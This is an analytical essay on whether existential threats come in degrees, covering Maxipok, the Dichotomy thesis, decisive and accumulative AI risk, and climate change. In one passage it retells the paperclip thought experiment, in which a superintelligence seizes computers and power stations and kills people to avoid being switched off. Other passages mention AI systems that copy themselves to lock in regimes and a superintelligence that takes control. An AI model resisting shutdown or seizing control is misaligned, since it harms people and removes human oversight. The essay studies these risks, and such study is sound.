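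However, the binary argument's conclusion is about the word "existential", which is used differently. When "existential" identifies a kind of threat, it works like "nuclear" in "nuclear weapon". It is odd to call one weapon "more nuclear" than another, but one nuclear weapon can be a thousand times as powerful as another. Similarly, the oddness of "more existential" is no evidence that two existential threats are equal.

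If a threat is existential because it *could* cause extinction, it is easier to accept that existential threats have grades. Kennedy and McNally describe adjectives, such as "wet", "open" and "bent", that apply to anything with even a little of the property. A table with a little water on it is wet, but another table can be wetter. If any chance of causing extinction makes a threat existential, then "existential" works like "wet", and a threat with a larger chance can be more existential.

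"Deadly" is an even closer comparison. Two people killed by different poisons are equally dead, but we can still call one poison deadlier if it kills a larger share of the people who swallow it.

### Borderline cases of extinction

The premise that extinction either happens or doesn't seems less secure once we ask exactly what extinction would require. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would need to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

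Suppose a plague kills everyone except forty people on a remote island, all of whom are sterile. Under the strict definition, humanity becomes extinct when the last of them dies, perhaps sixty years later. But the species had no future from the moment the plague ended. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, so he would presumably choose the earlier date. If a few of the islanders could still have children, there might be no clear point of no return, because a group that small might or might not recover.

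A slow decline is even harder to date. If people everywhere chose to have few or no children, the population might shrink for centuries without any disaster. On any given day, humans would either still exist or not, but there would be no clear answer to whether humanity was already doomed, because that would depend on how easily people could reverse the decline.

Non-human successors raise a different problem, because people disagree about who counts as human. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that philosophers use the word in many ways without clear agreement. Some include whatever beings come after us, even machines, so for them *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows for this too, because it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth.

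The question of what counts as extinction matters more for AI than for climate change or pathogens, since neither of those would leave a successor civilisation. If AI systems replaced us and built one, some people would call the result extinction and others would call it the next stage of humanity. Our descendants might also alter themselves a little in each generation, so that no child was clearly the first who wasn't human.

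Parfit himself didn't think survival was always a yes-or-no matter, even for one person. Most of us believe the question "Am I about to die?" must have a definite answer. Parfit argued that this could be true only if a person were something separate from their brain, body and experiences, which he denied. He compared the existence of people to that of nations. A nation can break up or merge with its neighbours so that there is no fact about whether it still exists, and the same could be true of a species gradually changing into something else.

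These cases show that the boundary of extinction is vague, but they don't refute the premise, because the disasters people usually have in mind, such as an engineered disease that leaves no survivors, are far from borderline. The cases do show that "all or nothing" depends partly on how one defines extinction, and that two people can use the word for different events.

*Endgame Philosophy* also objects that no event in recorded history meets the all-or-nothing standard, and that if one did, nobody would be left to confirm it. Under this standard, genocide counts only as a local disaster, although its perpetrators are trying to remove a way of being human from the Earth for good. The chapter quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

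That is a good objection to reserving the word "existential" for threats to the whole species. The disagreement is about whose existence counts, not about whether ending it is all or nothing, because a people also either has surviving members or has none.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Even when humanity has clearly died out, how it happened may matter. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between going extinct, which is a process, and being extinct, which is the state that follows. Very different processes can lead to that state. Everybody could freely decide not to have children, so that the last people die of old age, or a disease could kill billions of people in pain within a few weeks.

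Torres thinks extinction is bad only because of what happens to people during it. On this view the disease would be the worst disaster possible, while the voluntary ending might not be bad at all. Parfit and others also count everything that would have happened later, so they would see even the voluntary ending as a terrible loss. A few philosophers think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though nearly all of them reject killing to bring that about.

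Even if extinction is all or nothing, all extinctions need not be equally bad. Defenders of the binary view can reply with Parfit's point that the lost future is so large that how people die hardly matters. But this reply won't persuade people who share Torres's view, who think a threat that would kill everyone slowly and painfully is worse than one that would kill everyone in their sleep.

### Equal outcomes, unequal threats

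Suppose two threats would cause the same deaths, the same suffering and the same lost future, but threat A has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone this century and threat B has a 1 in 1,000 chance. These numbers are invented. If a government could remove only one threat, and either would take the same effort, it should remove A.

A standard way to compare such threats is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. As Globaïa explains, the Lancet Commission that studied global threats to health did this for each threat on its list. By this method, a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 billion years of healthy life counts the same as a 10 per cent chance of losing 1 billion. With 8 billion people alive, threat A has an expected death toll of 800 million and threat B one of 8 million. These figures are averages over the possible outcomes, not predictions, since each threat would kill either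 everybody or nobody. Threat A's expected toll is a hundred times larger than threat B's.

Suppose threat A has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, threat B has a 0.1 per cent chance, and the two are independent. The chance that humanity survives both is 0.9 × 0.999, or 89.91 per cent, so the total risk of extinction is 10.09 per cent. Removing B would lower this to 10 per cent, while removing A would lower it to 0.1 per cent. Even cutting A from 10 to 9 per cent would reduce the total risk about eleven times as much as removing B altogether.

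A defender of the binary view could accept all of this and still say that A is a *likelier* existential threat, not a *more existential* one. That position is consistent, but it reduces the claim that existential threats have no grades to a point about vocabulary, and it gives no reason to treat the two threats as equally urgent.

Probability is also hard to keep out of the definition. If any chance above zero means a threat "could" cause extinction, a great many things are existential threats, including some that no government would spend money on. Requiring a higher minimum avoids this, but whoever sets the minimum is already sorting threats by probability.

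### From the binary view to Maxipok

The binary argument does establish some narrower points. A war that kills half of humanity is not half an extinction, and a disaster that would certainly leave many healthy survivors is not an extinction threat, however likely it is. If all extinctions are equally bad, extinction threats need to be compared only by probability, not by severity.

Bostrom takes the same approach in his Maxipok rule, which applies to existential catastrophes of every kind. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. It follows if every future with an OK outcome has the same value, V, and every future with an existential catastrophe has a value of zero. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of the future is then (1 − *p*) × V. We can't change V, so the only way to raise the expected value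 is to reduce *p*.

In the two-threat example, the expected value starts at 0.8991V. Removing B raises it to 0.9V, and removing A raises it to 0.999V. Someone who denies that existential threats have grades can therefore still rank them by how much they add to *p*.

Bostrom contrasted Maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. No action can rule out extinction, so it is always the worst possible result. Under maximin, we should then choose whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen, which Bostrom thought would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok avoids this absurd conclusion because it takes into account how likely extinction is.

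Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, since there are moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. The calculation also rests on the assumption that every future is either very good or nearly worthless. Philosophers call this assumption the Dichotomy thesis, and some reject it.

Most people don't seem to set priorities this way. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, so even threat A would fall well short.

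Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Some participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people, which made the scale of extinction more obvious. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. Yet when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, education and homelessness, they gave extinction no more priority than the others did. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by harms didn't change another group's priorities either. The researchers suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed, though they did not closely examine whether participants cared more about people who are suffering now.

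## The argument that existential threats do come in degrees

People who hold the graded view can agree that extinction is all or nothing and still argue that threats come in degrees, because threats can differ in how likely they are to cause an existential catastrophe and in how much of humanity's future it would destroy. Some writers also distinguish threats that could cause a catastrophe through one sudden event from those that could do so through many smaller harms that build up over decades.

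### Probability

Part of the dispute comes from the word "risk", which people use for the source of a danger, its probability or the catastrophe itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also lists a fourth, the probability multiplied by the harm.

Existential risk comes in degrees if it means a probability or an expected harm, because both are quantities. If it means the probability of an existential catastrophe, a more likely threat carries more of it by definition. "More existential" will sound odd to someone who thinks of an existential risk as an event or a cause, because an asteroid strike either belongs in that category or doesn't.

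In 2002, Bostrom himself listed ways in which humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were. The deliberate misuse of self-copying microscopic machines came first and nuclear war second. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered organism fifth, a natural disease ninth and runaway warming eleventh. He meant the order as a basis for discussion, and after 24 years it is poor evidence of today's odds. He also used probability to decide which threats to list, leaving out supervolcanoes and supernovae because he thought them too unlikely to cause such a disaster.

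The most likely threat isn't always the one to tackle first. Bostrom counted a risk as more serious if people could do a lot to change its probability. Suppose one threat has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and nobody can change that, while another has a 1 per cent chance and a treaty would remove it. A government would make better use of its time by working on the treaty, even though the 5 per cent threat is the greater danger.

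### Severity and scope

Bostrom's grid sorts risks by scope and intensity, and probability is a third dimension that one can add to it.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide, or the permanent enslavement of a people |
| Global | Moderate warming, or a worldwide recession | An existential risk |

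The same kind of threat can appear in more than one cell. Bostrom thought an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been existential. A smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not be, because it wouldn't permanently destroy humanity's potential. It could still be terminal for the cities it hit.

The 2002 grid had a gap, which IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* illustrates with ageing. Ageing seems both global and terminal, since it affects everyone and kills those who live long enough, but humanity survives it because new generations replace the old ones. This is why Bostrom later extended the scale of scope to cover generations.

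Critics object to how the grid treats everything outside the existential cell. Bostrom wrote that, for humanity as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* criticizes scholars of existential risk for neglecting a huge body of research on genocide. It counts 43,926 results for "genocide" in JSTOR, a database of academic publications, and little more than 100 for "existential risk". This is a fair criticism of the field's reading, but it doesn't bear on whether genocide threatens the whole species.

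The grid is less useful for comparing existential threats with one another, since it puts them all in the same cell. Suppose extinction destroys 100 per cent of the future's value, and a catastrophe must destroy at least 90 per cent to count as existential. Extinction is then about 1.1 times as bad as the mildest existential catastrophe, while the probabilities of two threats can differ by a factor of a hundred. With a threshold that strict, the more probable existential threat will usually be the greater one. The exception is a future worse than extinction, such as one in which vast numbers of beings suffer for millions of years, because its value would be negative and there is no obvious limit to how negative it could be.

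### The path to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The first, decisive risk, comes from a sudden, enormous event, usually the creation of a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Her main example is Bostrom's well-known thought experiment in which people tell a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, which makes it better at taking over factories and power stations, and each gain makes it harder to stop. It may kill people to avoid being switched off, or turn their bodies into paperclips.

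Accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that wear society down until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust one another riot instead of cooperating on repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

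The final step, from a terrible crisis to a permanent collapse, is the weakest. Kasirzadeh accepts that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the world could not recover from it.

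The paths differ in kind, not degree, so the distinction doesn't by itself make one threat more existential than another. Accumulative risk does involve degrees, though, because each harm can make the final collapse more likely. To use invented numbers, a cyberattack might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a permanent collapse in a stable world and a 1 in 100 chance in one already close to breaking. Whatever weakened that world contributed to the risk, even if it could never have ended civilisation alone.

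Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Ord's term "existential risk factor" for such a contribution. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not be existential but could lead them to use weapons of mass destruction or develop worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can be a risk factor without reaching human-level intelligence, for instance if countries race to develop it and stop cooperating on other dangers. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) think the weaknesses of a complex system such as civilisation, and its exposure to hazards, may contribute most to the risk of its collapse.

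Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. She also cites Ord's contrast between climate change and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons came from a sudden scientific breakthrough, a few powerful people control them, and they pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe. Climate change comes from the choices of everyone in the world, and some level of catastrophe is certain, so the main question is how bad it will be.

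The comparison fits only in part. Accumulative risk requires a loss of resilience, a trigger and a permanent collapse, as well as a slow cause. Repeated crop failures could weaken many countries and a war over water could then trigger a collapse, but whether that collapse would be permanent is as uncertain as it is for AI. Once warming began to feed on itself, it would be closer to a decisive catastrophe, even though the greenhouse gases had built up slowly.

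Climate change is also easier to track than the harms of AI, because scientists can measure greenhouse gases as a single quantity, while lost jobs, surveillance and forged videos have no common unit. Pathogens could cause harm suddenly or gradually, since one engineered disease might be decisive, while a long series of natural outbreaks could exhaust health services and governments.

"Decisive" doesn't have to mean "sudden" either. Kasirzadeh illustrates the conventional view with Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, and a slow process can pass that point without anyone noticing.

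The difference in path matters most for prevention. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, like the international system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate regulators who share their findings, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system.

### The Dichotomy thesis

Bostrom's Maxipok rule rests on the Dichotomy thesis, which the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject in *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 21 January 2026). They define the thesis as the claim that the value life originating with humans adds to the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and that nothing we do can lead to an outcome in between.

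Maxipok follows from Dichotomy only with two more assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi accept. People must be able to change the probability that the future falls in the near-worthless group, and differences within each group must be tiny compared with the gap between the groups. Preventing catastrophe would then be almost the only way to do much good for the long-term future.

Bostrom was more cautious than this suggests. MacAskill and Assadi quote him saying that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall "relatively sharply" into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi examine three possible reasons to expect a sharp division.

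### Would every surviving civilisation converge?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would eventually achieve, say, 90 per cent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough, while those that stay far enough away escape.

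Their main objection is the possibility of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Societies without dictators could also misjudge what is good, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting on it.

One argument for convergence is economic. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds about the same. If f(x) = 10√x and g(y) = 0.1y, they spend the first 2,500 units on themselves and the rest on moral causes. Someone with a million units would therefore give away 99.75 per cent of them. As people become enormously rich, even those with only a weak wish to do good might spend nearly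 everything on moral causes.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes don't fade in this way. A person might want to live as long as possible or to collect stars the way others collect stamps, and many people might each want to be the richest. People who do spend their wealth on moral causes may also choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to their favourite god.

People who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, might come to agree as they shared evidence and arguments. This wouldn't work for people with fixed causes, because someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can agree on all the facts and still want different things. Everyone could also agree and be wrong.

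### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Dichotomy could also be true if value had a fairly low upper limit, because many different futures would then come close to that limit. MacAskill and Assadi express the value of an outcome o as V(o) = f(Σvᵢ(o)). Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person i, or zero if that person never exists, Σ is the sum over all possible people, and f is a function that always rises but never passes a fixed limit. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, has a limit of 1. A total wellbeing of one unit then gives a value of 0.76, two units give 0.96 and three give 0.995, so all wellbeing beyond three units adds less than 0.005.

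Common sense gives some support to the view that existential threats come in degrees. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of 100 billion very happy and free people at any one time, with little suffering and a flourishing natural environment. It seems foolish to give up that world for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better.

However, the limit must fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but well above what humanity has already achieved, or there would be little left to gain by surviving. A limit also makes the right choice today depend on irrelevant facts. If distant alien civilisations were already very happy, the universe might be close to the limit, and then helping people on Earth would add almost nothing.

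An even bigger problem is that suffering doesn't seem to have a lower limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Our descendants could reach about 10^22 star systems, so a future that filled them all with suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the happy world of 100 billion people was good. If the chance of that future were greater than 1 in 10^22, humanity's survival would have negative expected value, and Maxipok would be the wrong rule. Many of the victims might stop living if they could, but they might not have the choice, and 1 in 10^22 is an extremely low threshold.

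### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining defence works even if civilisations don't converge and value has no limit. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that creates the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that made valorium would be so enormously good that any other would be nearly worthless by comparison.

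They test a precise version of this claim, which compares the average value per unit of resources of two groups of uses. The first group is the best uses that future people are likely to make of resources, meaning those at least 90 per cent as efficient as the top one. The second is the less efficient uses that still do some good. The claim is true if the second group's average is less than a thousandth of the first's.

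The comparison has to be with what future people are likely to do, not with all possible arrangements of matter. Nearly all of those arrangements are worthless, but nearly all of them are also not working cars, and General Motors still makes cars because it is trying to.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do something similar.

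Most people would also probably prefer ten years as good as their best experiences to a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and ten neutral years otherwise. That suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But they may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, since there was no evolutionary pressure for humans to feel the greatest possible joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about the claim.

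### Divided resources and lasting change

Even if valorium exists, future groups might divide resources between them. If groups that make valorium control 30 per cent of the resources and the others create almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 30 per cent of its potential. A small change in that share would then change the total value only slightly, contrary to Dichotomy.

This argument works best with a few large groups. If millions of groups developed independently, the good and bad ones might average out to about the same total value in every future. That total would be hard to influence, so surviving until the division would matter most, as Maxipok implies.

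MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 per cent chance, and expects futures to be spread evenly from worthless to excellent if it is false, should expect many futures to fall in between. This would not follow if the stakes were so much higher under Dichotomy that it deserved most of the weight, but the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories with still higher stakes, without end.

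This argument matters only if smaller changes last. On one view, even world wars and global dictatorships eventually stop affecting the future, while extinction never does. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* quotes a milder version of this point, which is that extinction and other existential catastrophes have a clear mechanism that makes them permanent, while most plans to improve the distant future in other ways depend on speculative chains of cause and effect.

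MacAskill and Assadi think some values, institutions or division of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. AI with human-level abilities in every field could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, keeping backups and checking them for changes. Groups that settled other star systems might hold those systems forever, because the distances would make attack difficult. A dictator who held power for ten years could use that time to secure twenty more, and might then have AI that made the regime permanent. These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody can test whether one would last for millions of years. Even an AI system with fixed goals might act very differently as it learned more about the world.

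Climate change is a harder case for this argument. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that warming permanently reduces the future's value by 10 per cent. The expected loss is 2 per cent, twice that of a 1 per cent chance of extinction, even though a 10 per cent loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe. But this comparison assumes that the loss is permanent. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but not forever, and people might eventually remove it.

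### The world-government case

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts:

Overall impact of x = [P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)]

Here x is the action, and b is the baseline of wasting one's time or money instead. P(x) is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if we take the action, and K(x) is the expected value of the future if we take it and no catastrophe happens. P(b) and K(b) are the same quantities under the baseline. To keep the arithmetic simple, a future with a catastrophe counts as having zero value.

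The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the value the action adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The term after the plus sign is its trajectory impact, the value the action adds by changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

In their example, small terrorist groups can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make every later time 5 per cent less valuable.

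| | Without a world government | With a world government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | P(b) = 0.99 | P(x) = 1 |
| Value of the future if avoided | K(b) = 1 | K(x) = 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Overall, the world government lowers expected value by 0.04. Under Maxipok, governments should still create it, because it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe. With the same 5 per cent loss, it would be worth creating only if the original risk of extinction were above 5 per cent.

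MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. They list the rights of digital beings and the rules for settling space among these challenges. They don't claim that existential risk is unimportant, and both the extinction risk and the loss of freedom in their example are large enough to count as grand challenges.

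### Replies on behalf of Maxipok

The best reply is that a large permanent loss already counts as an existential catastrophe. Most changes that could permanently worsen the future might leave it less than a tenth as good as it would have been. If so, someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

Suppose instead that the world government has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny with almost no value, and otherwise does no harm. Then P(x) is 0.95 and K(x) is 1, so the existential impact is −0.04 and the trajectory impact is zero. The total is the same as before, but now Maxipok also counts against the world government. The difference is that authoritarian rule now has a small chance of destroying almost all value, rather than being certain to do limited damage.

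MacAskill and Assadi's example still works as they describe it, because a guaranteed loss of 5 per cent isn't drastic. But the reply makes it less clear how often people would face such a choice. If losses that seem permanent are usually either temporary or close to total, Maxipok will seldom mislead anyone. It could mislead people more often if future groups might divide the universe about equally between good and worthless uses.

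Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample doesn't defeat it. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter claim, that in the most important decisions any action close to the best overall must also be nearly as close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe. To replace Maxipok, they would need a rule that usually led to better decisions. They propose delaying irreversible choices, spreading power more widely and encouraging moral debate, but they don't show that pursuing these aims would do more good than following Maxipok.

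Maxipok also has a political advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world. They'd find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever, and if one of them tried to decide alone, it could start the conflict that everyone wanted to avoid.

A reader of the shorter version of MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* objected that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might help, but so might continuing in the hope of making it safe before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. This is a serious practical problem, but it's no reason to prefer grand challenges, since it is at least as hard to know which institutions will still be doing good in a million years.

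### What is left of the binary view

The binary view mostly holds if we apply it only to extinction. MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom's remark that "Extinction is quite dichotomous", which is consistent with their argument. If everyone dies and nothing replaces us, no future civilisation will exist whose value could be higher or lower. Threats that would cause this outcome differ in probability and in how much people would suffer, but not in how much of the future they would destroy.

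The binary view is much weaker for existential catastrophes that leave survivors. A permanent dictatorship could destroy 30, 60 or 95 per cent of the future's value, and someone has to decide how large a loss counts as drastic. Losses just above and just below that line will be almost equally bad, wherever it is drawn.

Even human extinction could vary in how bad it is, because the value of a successor civilisation of AI systems could be anywhere from terrible to excellent. An existential catastrophe could also leave humans alive. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a superintelligence that takes control and leaves almost nothing of value, but keeps some humans alive, as we have done with giant pandas.

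## The proposal to stop asking whether a threat is existential

In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) argue against asking whether a threat is existential, a question that the binary and graded views both assume is sensible. They study existential risk at Cambridge, where they had often heard colleagues conclude that climate change is not an existential risk and that their field could therefore ignore it. Beard and Kemp think the question is misguided even when the answer is yes, because it treats a likelihood as a yes-or-no matter, treats climate change as a single process, and relies on a term too vague to apply.

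### What is wrong with the question

Beard and Kemp's point about likelihood is close to the graded view. It is a good reason to ask "how much?" instead of "is it existential?", but someone could accept it and still call threats more or less existential.

They go further on climate change and argue against asking whether it could end humanity by itself, because nobody expects the world to warm while nothing else goes wrong. A heatwave, a failed harvest and a flooded port affect different people, some of whom can cope much better than others, and each can set off further problems. Warming also interacts with food shortages, zoonotic pathogens and even the explosiveness of volcanic eruptions, and some of these effects reinforce one another.

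This objection fits climate change better than it fits an engineered pathogen, which might be a single organism released on a single day. But the death toll from a pathogen would also depend on hospitals, food supplies and whether governments cooperated.

The complaint about vagueness concerns the standard definitions, which refer to humanity's "potential". Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, finds a paradox in Ord's version. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk first and then work out what its potential is through a "Long Reflection", a worldwide discussion that might last centuries. Until then, we'd be protecting something we couldn't define. The paradox is weaker than it looks, since parents can protect a child's future without knowing what the child will want to do with it. Still, Kemp is right that a climate scientist can't measure a threat to something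 so vaguely defined.

Bostrom's definition is more specific, but it counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that this covers both a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology and one in which a nuclear war soon kills everyone. Two outcomes in the same category needn't be equally bad, but most people would be surprised that the category includes the peaceful one. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having.

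Kemp also accuses other writers of answering an easier question. Ord asked whether the direct effects of warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether warming would make large-scale farming impossible. Both concluded that it wouldn't. But war or disease could still kill everyone who survived the heat, even if parts of the planet remained habitable.

### Naming what might cease to exist

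Beard and Kemp would return to the ordinary meaning of "existential risk", which is a risk to the existence of some particular thing, and have speakers say what that thing is. A risk to humanity's existence is extinction risk, and a risk to the existence of global industrial society is collapse risk, but the thing at risk could also be something else. They would then ask how much climate change, or any other driver, adds to the total risk in a given scenario.

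*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed similar definitions. It defines global catastrophic risk more narrowly than usual, because it sets a minimum loss.

| Term | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk | Human extinction within a stated period |
| Global catastrophic risk | The loss of 25 per cent of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades |
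| Global decimation risk | The loss of at least 10 per cent, with the same disruption, within years or decades |

With 8 billion people alive, the two thresholds are 2 billion and 800 million deaths. Kemp and his colleagues admit that these are partly arbitrary. They define an "extinction threat" as a plausible and significant contributor to extinction risk, and concede that "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous. Somebody still has to decide whether climate change contributes enough to count, which is a yes-or-no question much like whether it is existential.

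The new question usefully draws attention to the condition of the society that a danger hits. Beard and Kemp suggest that 3°C of warming might be manageable in a world with good technology, little inequality and governments that trust one another, but catastrophic in a divided world with mass-produced autonomous weapons. Kemp gives the example of the Maya city-state of Caracol, which survived one drought with few signs of breakdown, while a second, similar drought coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality had weakened the city by the second drought. One city can't establish a general rule, but the example suggests that the size of a drought is a poor guide to the damage.

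### How a driver can add to a risk it could not cause alone

Kemp illustrates the idea with an imagined scenario involving all of the Big Three. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because AI systems used more energy than expected. After a huge hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This provokes other countries, whose citizens are already angry and misled by AI-made fakes, and a nuclear war follows. The war stops the spraying, so temperatures rise sharply when the nuclear winter ends. Animals move and pass new diseases to people, and an altered smallpox virus escapes from an abandoned laboratory. The survivors can't rebuild industry because earlier generations have used up the easily reached fossil fuels, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

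The story is speculative, as Kemp says, and a long chain of events is less likely than any one event in it. His conclusion from the story, that "No single hazard is an existential risk", seems too strong. The 60-mile-wide asteroid in Gizmodo's example would leave no survivors, however equal and cooperative the society it hit. Kemp's conclusion is more convincing for dangers that people might survive if they responded well.

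A simpler example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a pandemic from an engineered pathogen. Such a pandemic would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone if harvests and hospitals are in good order, and a 5 per cent chance if severe warming has already damaged them. Severe warming has a 40 per cent chance of happening, doesn't affect the chance of a pandemic, and could never kill everyone by itself.

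| World | Calculation | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Both dangers present | 0.1 × (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.05) | 0.26 per cent |
| Severe warming prevented | 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.10 per cent |
| Pandemic prevented | 0 | 0 per cent |

We would have to say that warming could not cause extinction alone. Yet preventing severe warming would remove 0.16 of the 0.26 percentage points of total risk, or more than 60 per cent. A government that ignored warming because it "isn't existential" would make a serious mistake.

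In this example, preventing the pandemic would remove all 0.26 points of extinction risk, and preventing severe warming would remove 0.16. These add up to more than the total because some of the extinctions need both dangers, so preventing either would avoid them. We therefore can't divide the risk into separate shares for climate change, pathogens and AI. If a new vaccine ended the danger from the pathogen, warming's contribution to extinction risk would also fall to zero, although the planet would be just as hot. Beard and Kemp tie a threat's contribution to particular scenarios because it always depends on what else is happening.

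It's also hard to know which numbers to use. Kemp calls Ord's estimate for climate change largely baseless, and argues that even the best forecasters have little accuracy more than a year ahead. That criticism applies at least as much to his own question, because the example needed four probabilities, while a direct guess at the chance of extinction would have needed only one.

### Baum's case for "global catastrophic risk"

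Seth Baum, who heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, would rather avoid the word "existential". In Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?*, he says that "existential risk" literally means a risk to existence, so he considers it an "abuse of the phrase" to include futures in which people survive in a much worse state. He cares about those futures too, so he prefers a term that covers them. Like Kemp, he thinks it is more useful to ask whether climate change raises the risk of a global catastrophe than whether it would be one by itself. Baum finds it very easy to answer yes. But the question may be too easy, since trade wars, corruption and many other things also raise that risk, and a government would still need to know how much each one matters.

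The broader term is no more precise. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, lists definitions with thresholds as high as the death of a quarter of humanity and as low as millions of deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage, an amount a single hurricane can cause.

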